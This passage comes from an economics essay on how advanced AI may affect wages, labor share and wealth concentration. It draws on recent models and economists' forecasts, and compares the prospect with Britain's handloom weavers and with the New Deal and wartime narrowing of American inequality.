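| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some never | They collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

Faster automation raises wage growth up to a point. With the paper's parameters, and as long as some tasks always remain for people, wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above about 18% a year, investment cannot keep up and wages permanently stop growing.

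In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stagnate. The paper's starting values imply that the wage falls 64%, from about 1.4 units to 0.5. Growth that fast depends on machines being able to keep building machines without running short of anything. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that earns a tenth of income, workers do worse. Even under business as usual, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce.

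Workers do better in two other versions of the model. If AI also speeds up research, the new technology raises wages along with the returns to capital. And if a society chooses to reserve enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, labor stays scarce. Licensing laws could have a similar effect for lawyers and doctors, though everyone else would face higher prices or lost output.

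*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a different account of the same scenario. Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work. Producing energy and food is bottleneck work, while his examples of supplementary work include hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

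As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the rest. In both kinds of work, the cost of the computing that could replace workers limits their wages. If $30 of computing can do an hour of a lawyer's work, no client will pay a lawyer more than $30 for it, however rich the country becomes. Lawyers might keep working in large numbers because replacing them at that wage would save little.

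Output keeps growing with computing power while wages level off, so the labor share falls toward zero. That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But AI may need much less computing than a brain for many tasks, as calculators do for arithmetic.

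Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay after AGI is at least as high as before it. If it were lower, a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce. This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing and, in his model, no other capital either. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to exactly what people would earn in an economy without capital. Workers today earn far more than that because they have buildings, vehicles and computers to work with. Restrepo's guarantee would protect their present pay only if the zone without AI could keep its share of these things, and of land and energy.

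His result covers workers as a group, so individual workers can still lose. If computing is scarce, AI takes over tasks slowly and people have time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful and the limit is what AI has learned to do, firms adopt each new ability immediately. In that case, radiologists could keep high pay for years because hospitals still need them for one last task, then lose the premium as soon as AI masters it.

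### Wealth after full automation

In Korinek and Suh's model, one representative household does all the work and owns all the machines, so its income rises even when wages collapse. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from the end of 2025, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what happens when some people own much more than others. The French economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate unless governments or wars prevent it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right about a future in which AI and robots can replace workers.

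So far, the need for workers has limited how far savers could pull ahead of people without wealth. As savers build up capital, there are fewer workers for each machine, so returns on capital fall and wages rise. People without wealth then have more to save. If machines can run without workers, returns need not fall and wages no longer catch up.

Suppose capital always earns 10% a year. One family has $10 million and reinvests four-fifths of its returns, so its fortune grows by 8% a year. Another has $100,000, needs most of the returns to live on, and reinvests a fifth, so its savings grow by 2%. After 50 years the first family has about $470 million and the second about $270,000. The first family started out 100 times as rich as the second and is now more than 1,700 times as rich.

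This argument depends on machines replacing nearly all human work. In Korinek and Suh's model, labor stays scarce and wages keep growing if people keep many tasks, whether because machines cannot do them or because clients insist on a person. Restrepo's result weakens that objection, since the cost of computing would still cap pay for the work people kept.

The assumption that returns on capital never fall is also open to doubt. If production needs land, minerals or anything else that savers cannot make more of, each additional machine adds less to output, and returns decline even if machines do all the work. Wealth could still concentrate, but among the people who own the scarce resource.

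Large fortunes may also shrink when heirs spend them, divide them or invest them badly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) models households that earn persistently different returns, with poorer newcomers replacing those who die. This turnover stops wealth from concentrating without limit. The richest 1% end up with about 24% of wealth and the richest tenth with about 53%, less than the richest tenth of Americans already own. But Wossnig fitted this benchmark to today's advanced economies, so the figures are only mildly reassuring about an automated one. In the simulation of a country that imports its AI, foreigners eventually own around 70% of the capital.

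The wealth gap can widen without anyone becoming poorer. The second family in the example still has more after 50 years than at the start. But people with no savings would depend on wages or public support, and Trammell and Patel's argument is most worrying for them.

### Narrower pay gaps, richer owners

Today's AI can do much less than the systems in these models, and its first effects on pay could favor the poor. The research institute RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarizes a January 2026 paper by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle that models how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, affect wages across the economy. In their model, average real income rises by 8.7%. High school dropouts gain about 9.3%, and the most highly educated groups gain the least.

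In Carpena and Galle's model, pay in an occupation depends on how easily AI replaces its workers, how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper, and how easily workers can move to other jobs. Language models mostly do the work of well-paid office staff. Mechanics and drivers keep their tasks and benefit from cheaper services. Some technicians and clerks move into manual jobs, which limits the gain there and spreads the losses in demand more evenly. Wages rise in every occupation, though least for scientific technicians and administrative staff. If changing jobs is harder than Carpena and Galle assume, the gains will be more unequal.

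These results depend on the productivity gains that Carpena and Galle assume. They take those gains from an experiment with management consultants and scale them to other occupations according to exposure, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Poorer workers also have only a small advantage in percentage terms, and they can gain less in dollars. A dropout who earns $30,000 would gain about $2,800, or 9%, while a lawyer who earns $150,000 and gained 8% would get an extra $12,000.

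The summary does not cover capital's share of income, which can rise while pay becomes more equal. Consider an economy of eight ordinary workers and two professionals:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of each ordinary worker | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Pay of each professional | $150,000 | $120,000 |
| Total income from capital | $300,000 | $480,000 |
| Labor share | 70% | 60% |

A professional's pay falls from three times an ordinary worker's to twice. If outside shareholders own the capital, the professionals are worse off and the shareholders receive 60% more. If the two professionals own it equally, each one's total income rises from $300,000 to $360,000, which is still six times an ordinary worker's income despite the smaller gap in pay.

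Rockall and her co-authors found a similar split in their model of British households. Whether AI reduces the advantage of high earners may therefore depend on whether one counts just their salaries or their total income.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Trammell, collected numerical forecasts of such outcomes for the United States. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

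The experts received $100 an hour for a survey that took about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those who did not, and the results give more weight to underrepresented groups.

Respondents gave their overall forecasts and then forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
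- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineers and paralegals. It can finish years of research in months or days.

The scenarios describe only what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not firms have adopted it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They answered before most of 2026's advances and might now consider the rapid scenario more likely.

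| Median forecast by economists | Latest figure | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

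The growth figures are averages over the five years before each date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey team, notes that the richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939.

Labor force participation, the share of adults working or seeking work, would fall even without much progress in AI, because the population is aging. The economists expect it to be 59.2% in 2050 in the slow scenario. *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, an article in the human resources magazine HRD, gives 57.0% for the moderate scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios to AI. They multiply that gap by about 270 million adults to get 11 million people, which they round to 10 million and describe as lost jobs. Some of these people might choose to stop working, for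 instance because their shares had made them rich enough to retire.

The forecasts imply higher pay along with a smaller share, as Autor and Kausik would expect. With rapid progress, GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion, and workers would get 45% of it instead of 50%:

0.45 × $54.7 trillion ≈ $24.6 trillion, compared with 0.50 × $43.7 trillion ≈ $21.9 trillion

Workers' total pay would be about 13% higher in the rapid scenario, and about 19% higher per person in the labor force, because the labor force would be smaller. Income from capital would be 38% higher. These figures are only a rough combination of separate medians, but the economists' direct forecasts of household income are similar. They expect median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to about $93,000 in 2050 overall, or $100,000 with rapid progress.

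None of the groups expects growth close to the 18% in Korinek and Suh's model. The AI experts come closest, with a median forecast of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s under rapid progress. The economists' most common reason for caution was that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned aging, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Those are good reasons to expect a slow start, but weaker reasons to expect growth of only 3.5% two decades after AI has overtaken people at most tasks.

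Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Individual economists are also unsure. If AI advances rapidly, they see a 10% chance that labor force participation in 2050 will be below about 45.5% and a 10% chance that it will be above 61%. At the lower rate, the labor force would have about 35 million fewer people than in their overall forecast.

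## Britain's early factories and the handloom weavers

The economists' forecasts imply that workers' total pay will rise even if AI advances rapidly. In Britain, where the first cotton factories opened in the late 18th century, output per worker grew for decades before most workers gained much. Historians still argue about the size of that gap, but much less about the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home, earned good money around 1800 and were destitute a generation later.

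### Sixty years of slow wage growth

The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *Engels' pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average wage rose by only 12% after inflation. If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840 (1.46 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.30). Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in a book of 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%.

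In Allen's figures, profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late 18th century to over 40% in the middle of the 19th, while labor's share fell from about 60% to around half.

Allen's explanation starts with inventions such as spinning machines and the steam engine. They made workers more productive, but only if someone paid for the machines, and for houses and streets in the growing factory towns. Firms could rarely use extra workers in place of this capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.2 in 1810, which means firms needed the two in nearly fixed proportions. Capital became scarce, so its owners earned more while wages stalled.

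Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. Higher profits therefore paid for more investment, which rose from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the century Britain had enough capital to match its new technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

Allen fitted his model to how income was divided in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared, because Britain no longer had to equip so many additional workers. Crafts and Mills also find, in *Considering the Counterfactual* (2022), that sudden increases in population growth were largely responsible for the slow rise in wages.

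### The dispute over the figures

The 12% figure comes from the historian Charles Feinstein. The economist Gregory Clark, whose work includes *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), estimates a much larger rise in real wages, of 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. The figures in *Unreal wages* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019), which cover people hired by the year, give a rise of 35%.

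Feinstein and Clark estimate nearly the same money wages but disagree about prices. Clark at first assumed that working-class families spent 18.5% of their budget on bread and flour, relying partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Feinstein assumed about 30%. Allen combined the better parts of both price indices in *Pessimism preserved* (2007) and got a result close to Feinstein's. Clark later gave bread more weight, but his price estimates still differ from Feinstein's and Allen's after 1815. Even in Clark's figures, real wages hardly rose until well into the 1810s.

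The economic historian Nicholas Crafts accepts Allen's wage series but not his conclusions. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he uses newer GDP data and finds that output per worker rose by 38% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 21%. These figures cut the shortfall in pay from 30% to about 15%.

Crafts also finds that labor's share of income was about the same in 1840 as in 1780. Wages can lag behind output without a fall in the labor share if workers buy different things from what they make. British workers spent much of their pay on food, while the country's fastest-growing industry made cotton goods, which were getting cheaper. Between 1800 and 1830, output per worker rose by 10%. Pay rose by only 5% measured against the prices of what workers bought, but by 19% measured against the prices of what Britain produced.

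Much of the gain from cheaper cloth therefore went to the people who bought it, many of them abroad. Cotton made up 42% of British exports by 1814–1816. A given quantity of British exports bought about 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. In the example of the will, competition passes the saving to the client in the same way.

Crafts is more convincing than Allen on labor's share of income, partly because Allen later estimated that share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Profits did take a larger share, but mostly at the expense of landowners. The slow improvement in living standards is harder to dispute, unless Clark is right about prices.

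### How machines first helped the weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300 hours. Many women who had spun at home lost their income, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and their pay rose sharply.

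In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2017) calculates that handloom weavers' scarce skill earned them 93% more between 1793 and 1817 than they would otherwise have made. The table combines his counts with pay figures in old pence (240 to the pound).

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power | Weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | – | – | 75 (in 1770) |
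| 1792 | 95,000 | – | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | 0% | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 99 |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 75 (in 1830) |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | – |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% | – |

High pay also made it worthwhile to replace the weavers. William Horrocks patented a power loom in 1802 that passed the thread across the cloth 35 times a minute, about half the speed of a good handloom weaver. It could still compete because factories ran longer hours, hired women at lower wages and needed only one weaver for two looms, thanks to another new machine. Allen calculates that at the cloth prices of those years, a power loom had to reach 33 passes a minute to cover its costs. If weavers had earned no premium, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, a speed that inventors reached only around 1820.

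Ulster's linen industry supports his argument. With minor changes, power looms could weave linen, but Irish manufacturers kept using handlooms in the 1840s because labor was cheap. They began to switch in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had raised wages.

### The collapse in pay

Daron Acemoglu, who developed the task model with Restrepo, and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson retell the weavers' story as a warning about AI. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), they attribute the collapse in pay to the power loom. The dates only partly support this, because weekly pay fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, when handlooms still made about 90% of the cloth.

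Over the same years the number of weavers grew by 30%. Weaving was easy to learn and required no license, and people could do it at home with little equipment. Competition from new weavers probably explains more of the early fall in pay than the machines do. The power loom then kept pay from ever recovering.

In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds by 1818–1825. Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a family of six earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833, and still had to maintain its looms. Weavers who petitioned Parliament had a reason to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts.

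Few weavers could easily move to the factories, which employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820 and preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence. The historian E. P. Thompson stressed that families had worked together at home and set their own hours, whereas factory workers worked the hours the owner set.

Factory workers also gained little. Their weekly pay was 121 pence in 1806 and 124 pence in 1820, and after inflation it hardly rose until about 1850.

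### Why wages rose later

Most historians agree that real wages across the economy were rising steadily by the late 1830s. Investment is a plausible cause. In Allen's figures, growth in capital per worker added 0.13 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.37 points between 1830 and 1860. His model also tracks wages reasonably well after 1860, a period he did not use to fit it. But he designed the model partly to explain a fall in labor's share of income that may never have happened.

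The evidence for new kinds of work is also good. Railways spread from 1830, and factories later needed more designers, mechanics and clerks. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. This growth began while average wages were still stagnant, so new jobs for some people did not immediately raise pay for everyone.

Food prices explain the pause better than the recovery. The Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain until 1846, kept bread expensive. In the 1840s, pay rose by 17% measured against the prices of what workers bought and by 18% measured against the prices of what Britain produced. If cheaper food had driven the recovery, the first figure would have been larger than the second. Cheap American grain helped from the 1870s, but by then wages had been rising for decades.

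Political change came too late to start the rise in wages. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and most working men in the towns gained the vote only in 1867. Parliament lifted its ban on unions in 1824 but did not secure their legal position until 1871. Laws of 1833 and 1847 kept young children out of most textile mills and limited the hours of women and teenagers, which improved working conditions more clearly than pay. Unions and votes may still have helped wages keep up with output later in the century.

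Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on politics. They argue that workers share in growth only if technology creates new tasks for them and they have enough power to claim part of the proceeds. They say the economist David Ricardo learned this. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he changed his mind in print, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress persuaded him, though nobody has found proof.

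They also argue that neither the machines nor the harsh factories were inevitable. AI could support workers' judgment, as Autor hopes, or it could replace people and monitor those who remain. The history of the power loom partly supports them, since inventors did respond to incentives. But the incentive was the weavers' high pay, and no one had to intend the weavers' poverty for it to happen. High pay in law, medicine and software gives AI companies the same reason to automate those fields first.

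### Weavers and today's professionals

Of the three professions, software developers most resemble the weavers, because they had a boom with high pay and no license limits their number. A license might have protected weavers from the newcomers who crowded into the trade, but it would not have stopped the power loom unless the law also required a weaver for every piece of cloth. Doctors have something like this second protection when they must sign a report on a scan.

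Professionals also have advantages that the weavers lacked. Many own shares, their schooling qualifies them for other work, and they have the vote and strong associations. Young developers who cannot find a first job have the schooling and the vote but no association to defend them.

In one way the weavers' position was better than that of today's professionals, because the power loom threatened only their trade. By the mid-1800s, building laborers earned three to four times as much as weavers. If Amodei is right, a lawyer who retrains as an accountant will face competition from AI there too. Crafts rejects the Industrial Revolution as a model for AI partly because its technology spread slowly and unevenly. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of British workers.

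In Allen's model, investment eventually helped British workers, but it may not help professionals today. Machines and buildings were then hard to use without people, so investment in them eventually made workers more valuable. If AI can easily replace people, investment in computing power may make workers less valuable.

AI is also likely to spread faster. Power looms wove about 5% of cotton cloth in 1815 and 95% in 1845, so a weaver who was 25 when the change began was 55 when it ended. Each loom needed a place in a factory with a steam engine, at a cost of about £45. That was almost a year's pay for a weaver in 1806 and about three years' pay in 1830. By accepting lower pay, weavers made the looms less attractive to buy and probably kept their trade alive longer. A lawyer cannot delay AI in this way if $10 of computing does four hours of legal work.

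Hospitals and courts may still adopt AI slowly, as happened in radiology. Over thirty years, much of the adjustment can come from young people choosing other work, but if the change takes only the five years that Amodei considers possible, far more of the adjustment will fall on people in mid-career.

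## The New Deal and the fall in American inequality

British pay caught up with output slowly, starting before most workers had the vote or secure unions. In the United States, the gap between high and low incomes narrowed much faster, mostly in the 1940s, a few years after Congress passed several laws to help workers. The laws were part of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, which had left about a quarter of American workers unemployed by 1933. Politicians and AI companies now cite the New Deal as a model for sharing the gains from AI. But the gap narrowed mainly during the Second World War, so it is easy to give the laws too much credit.

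### What the laws did

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, known as the Wagner Act, gave most employees of private companies the right to form a union. A new federal board could hold an election at a workplace, and if most workers voted for a union, the employer had to bargain with it. Employers could no longer legally fire people for joining a union. The act left wages to negotiation but made it easier for workers to threaten a strike together.

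The Social Security Act of the same year created pensions for retired workers and paid for them with a tax on wages. From 1937, workers and employers each paid 1% of the first $3,000 of a worker's annual pay. Monthly pensions began only in 1940, so at first the program took more out of workers' pay than it returned. The act also pushed states to set up unemployment insurance, which lets people who lose a job wait longer for a decent one.

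The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 introduced a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, which rose to 40 cents by 1945. It also required employers to pay time and a half for overtime, which at first meant hours beyond 44 a week and, from 1940, hours beyond 40. Someone who worked 48 hours at 40 cents an hour then earned $20.80 instead of $19.20. Congress hoped many employers would avoid the extra cost by giving the last eight hours to someone else.

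Taxes on the rich rose too. The largest increase before the war came in 1932, when Roosevelt's predecessor, Herbert Hoover, signed a law setting the top income tax rate at 63%. Congress raised the top rate to 79% starting in 1936, but only on income above $5 million. Most families earned too little to pay any income tax.

None of the three labor laws covered farm workers or domestic servants, so Social Security pensions at first excluded about two-thirds of Black workers. Some historians blame Southern members of Congress who wanted to keep Black labor cheap, while others point to the difficulty of collecting a wage tax from farms and private homes. Congress brought many of these workers into Social Security in the 1950s and extended the minimum wage to some farm workers in 1966 and to most domestic workers in 1974. The Wagner Act still excludes both groups.

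### When the gap closed

In *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998*, Piketty and Saez (2003) used tax returns to estimate how much of the country's income went to the richest households each year. Their figures leave out capital gains.

| Year | Share of the richest tenth | Share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 46.1% | 19.6% |
| 1933 | 45.0% | 15.8% |
| 1936 | 44.8% | 17.6% |
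| 1940 | 44.4% | 15.7% |
| 1944 | 31.6% | 10.5% |
| 1953 | 31.4% | 9.1% |

In the New Deal years before the war, the richest tenth's share of income hardly moved. It then fell by almost 13 percentage points in four years and stayed near its new level until the 1970s.

Judging by the figures, the average income of the richest tenth rose by about 18% after inflation between 1940 and 1944, while the average for everyone else roughly doubled, from $7,600 to $15,600 in 1998 dollars. Living standards rose less than incomes, because price controls and rationing hid some of the inflation and more family members went out to work.

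Piketty and Saez's income series shows that the New Deal's laws did not quickly change what people earned. The series counts income before personal taxes, so it cannot show how much the New Deal's taxes took from the rich.

### The war economy

War production brought nearly full employment, which the New Deal had not achieved. Unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944, while millions of men were away in the armed forces. Factories competed for people they would once have turned down, and this raised pay most for the lowest-paid workers.

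The government also controlled wages, mainly to hold down inflation. For important occupations in each region, the National War Labor Board set a rate called a bracket, often about 10% below the average wage (Vickers and Ziebarth 2024, *The Labor Earnings Distribution During and After World War II*). Suppose typists in one region earned an average of $1 an hour and the bracket was 90 cents. An employer could raise a typist's pay from 70 cents to 90 without special permission. A typist earning $1.20 kept that wage but could get no raise, so the gap between the two could shrink from 71% to 33%.

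At its peak, the board had authority over nearly 80% of private employment. Vickers and Ziebarth calculate that if every worker below the bracket had risen to it by 1945, the ratio between high and low wages within the same occupation and area would have fallen by about 29%. They treat this as an upper limit because employers did not have to give the raises and some may have evaded the ceilings. By 1949, the ratio was only about 5% lower than in 1939, although errors in the 1950 census data make that figure unreliable.

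In an earlier paper, Vickers and Ziebarth (2021) found traces of the policy in census data from decades later, with wider pay gaps where the brackets had been higher. But wage controls probably explain why the change happened quickly better than why it lasted. They also did little to narrow the pay gaps between occupations, such as clerks and laborers, or between people with more and less schooling.

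Taxes rose far more during the war than during the New Deal. By 1944 the top rate was 94% on income above $200,000, and the number of Americans who paid income tax had grown from about four million to more than 40 million. Higher taxes on companies reduced the dividends they could pay, which directly lowered the measured incomes of the rich. Piketty and Saez suggest that high personal taxes then kept large fortunes from recovering because their owners had less to reinvest, but they stress that they cannot prove this.

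### How much unions contributed

The War Labor Board also promoted unions in companies with defense contracts, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the New Deal from those of the war. This used to be difficult to study mainly because the government did not regularly ask people whether they belonged to a union until 1973. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) uses opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, that put this question to about 980,000 people between 1936 and 1986.

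Between 11% and 15% of households had a union member from 1937 to 1940. The share roughly doubled during World War II and peaked in the early 1950s. Throughout the period, union households had 10–20% more income than similar households without a union member. The advantage was largest for people with little schooling and, from the mid-1940s, for nonwhite families. Unions at their peak therefore helped many Black industrial workers, even though the New Deal had left out Black farm and domestic workers.

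Farber and colleagues estimate in several ways how much of the fall in inequality between 1936 and 1968 came from unions. Comparing trends across states gives 14–17%, while analyzing national trends gives 35%. Calculating what union families would have earned without a union gives about 24%, but this leaves out any effect on other workers, such as raises by employers who wanted to keep unions out.

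States with more unions might have become more equal for other reasons, so Farber and colleagues also look at changes that came from the federal government. They count the workers in each state who joined unions through the new federal elections under the Wagner Act and through strikes for recognition between 1935 and 1938. They also measure the value of the defense contracts each state received during the war. Union membership grew more in states where either number was larger. States with more defense contracts also saw a larger fall in the share of income going to the richest tenth. The estimated effect of the Wagner Act alone on that share is too uncertain to rule out zero.

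To test whether defense contracts raised low wages simply by creating factory jobs, Farber and colleagues compare 1938 with 1947, after the war boom had ended, and then repeat the test for the Korean War. The states that got most of the contracts in World War II did so again in the Korean War, but this time the government attached no pro-union conditions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed more in those states than in others. This is good evidence that the World War II rules for unions mattered.

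The size of the effect is much less certain. Combined, the two tests imply that a 10-point rise in union membership cuts the richest tenth's share by 6.2 points. Membership rose by about 13 points during the war, which would explain eight of the ten points the share lost between 1938 and 1947. That leaves little for full employment, taxes and wage controls to explain, so the estimate is probably too high for the country as a whole. It rests on two events and fewer than 50 states, and Farber and colleagues warn against applying it to other periods.

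The Wagner Act's clearest contribution may have been to make the wartime growth of unions possible. In the states where unions later grew most, workers had gone on strike more often than elsewhere since at least 1914, but they had usually lost. They built lasting unions only in the decade or so after 1935, when the federal government took their side.

### Schooling and the disputed figures

The economists Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo gave the period its name in *The Great Compression* (1992), which compares the wages of men at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The higher-paid man earned about 4.3 times as much as the lower-paid one in 1940 and about 2.9 times as much in 1950. During the 1940s, pay gaps also narrowed between graduates and others, between older and younger workers, and among people with similar jobs and schooling. By the late 1980s, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles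 was as wide as it had been in 1940.

Goldin and Margo attribute some of the fall in wage inequality in the 1940s to the war and the War Labor Board, but much of it to supply and demand. Industrial demand for unskilled workers rose just as the number of educated workers was growing quickly, so the extra pay for education shrank. Goldin and Margo also tested whether the Depression had made wages unusually unequal by 1939, in which case the 1940s would only have restored the old pattern. In the working-paper version, Goldin and Margo (1991) report evidence against this.

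Schooling explains why the gap stayed narrow better than it explains why the gap closed so fast. The number of graduates changes slowly, but most of the fall in the richest tenth's share took place between 1941 and 1944. Unions explain only about 17% of the fall in college graduates' pay advantage between 1936 and 1968, according to Farber and colleagues. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since education affected the gap between graduates and others, while unions mainly raised the pay of the worst-paid workers toward the middle.

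In *How Pronounced is the U-Curve?*, Geloso, Magness and colleagues (2022) conclude that Piketty and Saez overstate inequality before 1960, that inequality fell less during the war than Piketty and Saez estimate, and that the Great Depression mattered more than the war. Their revision would not much help the case that the New Deal reduced inequality. Even in Piketty and Saez's figures, the richest 1%'s share of income fell by almost four percentage points between 1928 and 1933, before any of these laws existed. Business losses are the obvious cause. Vickers and Ziebarth also point out that the revised series still shows a sharp drop during the war.

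The wage statistics also need correcting for high earners who stopped being employees. In *Top Earners and the Great Compression*, Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco (2024) show that higher corporate taxes from 1938 encouraged owners to run their businesses as partnerships. A highly paid manager who became a partner disappeared from the wage statistics, even if their income stayed the same. They estimate that this shift, together with growth in the number of workers, exaggerates the fall in wage inequality in the 1940s by about 30%. The remaining fall is still large, and most of it came from higher pay at the bottom.

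Social Security files are one of the best sources on wages in these years, but they leave out farm and domestic workers, who were among the worst paid, because the program did not cover them. So studies based on these files cannot show how far the poorest workers caught up.

### The postwar bargains

Wartime controls ended soon after the war, but the income gap did not widen again for about 25 years. In *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*, Levy and Temin (2007) attribute this to institutions, above all strong unions, progressive taxes and a high minimum wage. The top income tax rate was 91% for most of the 1950s.

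Their main example is the Treaty of Detroit, a five-year contract that the United Auto Workers signed with General Motors in 1950. The company promised yearly raises, protection against inflation, pensions and health insurance, and got five years without major strikes in return. Other large employers copied parts of the deal. *Paul Krugman’s Nostalgianomics*, an essay critical of this account, summarizes the account's central claim as the idea that median wages kept pace with productivity.

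Between 1980 and 2005, productivity rose by 67.4%, while the median weekly earnings of full-time workers rose by 14%, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*, a summary of Temin's research project.

Unions had weakened by then, and Congress had cut top tax rates. But Farber and colleagues estimate that the decline of unions accounts for only 10–21% of the increase in inequality since 1968. Growth in the number of graduates had also slowed, which raised their pay. Levy and Temin are probably right that institutions mattered, but there is little evidence that the Treaty of Detroit alone could have kept the gap narrow.

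### Lawyers and doctors

The New Deal did little for licensed professionals directly. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 exempted them from its minimum wage and overtime rules. Lawyers and doctors with their own practices had no employer to bargain with, and Social Security did not cover lawyers until 1956 or doctors until 1965. The union pay advantage was also smaller for the highly educated. In the surveys Farber and colleagues studied, each extra year of schooling reduces a union household's income advantage by about four percentage points, so four years of college would cancel most of it.

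Professionals relied on licensing and on keeping the government from setting their fees. The American Medical Association's opposition helped persuade Roosevelt's advisers to leave health insurance out of the Social Security Act. During World War II, Congress exempted professional fees from price controls.

Doctors also benefited from wage controls on other workers. The War Labor Board did not count modest health insurance as a raise, so employers who could not offer higher pay offered insurance. Patients with insurance could afford more treatment, and the number of doctors grew slowly because medical schools admitted few students.

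Many professionals today work for hospitals, large firms or technology companies. Nearly all software developers are employees, and the Wagner Act gives most of them the right to form a union, but few have done so.

### Bargaining when employers need fewer people

In the 1930s a union had power because a strike could stop the factory. How much it could win depended on what the work was worth and on what the employer could do instead. With AI, the limits on pay are roughly

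lowest pay the worker accepts ≤ agreed pay ≤ the smaller of (value of the work, cost of having AI do it)

Suppose an hour of a junior lawyer's work is worth $200 to the firm and the lawyer would accept $80. A strong union could push the pay to almost $200. If AI can do the same work for $100, the union can't push the pay above $100, as in Restrepo's model. If AI can do it for $10, the firm has no reason to employ the lawyer even at $80, and a strike would not change that.

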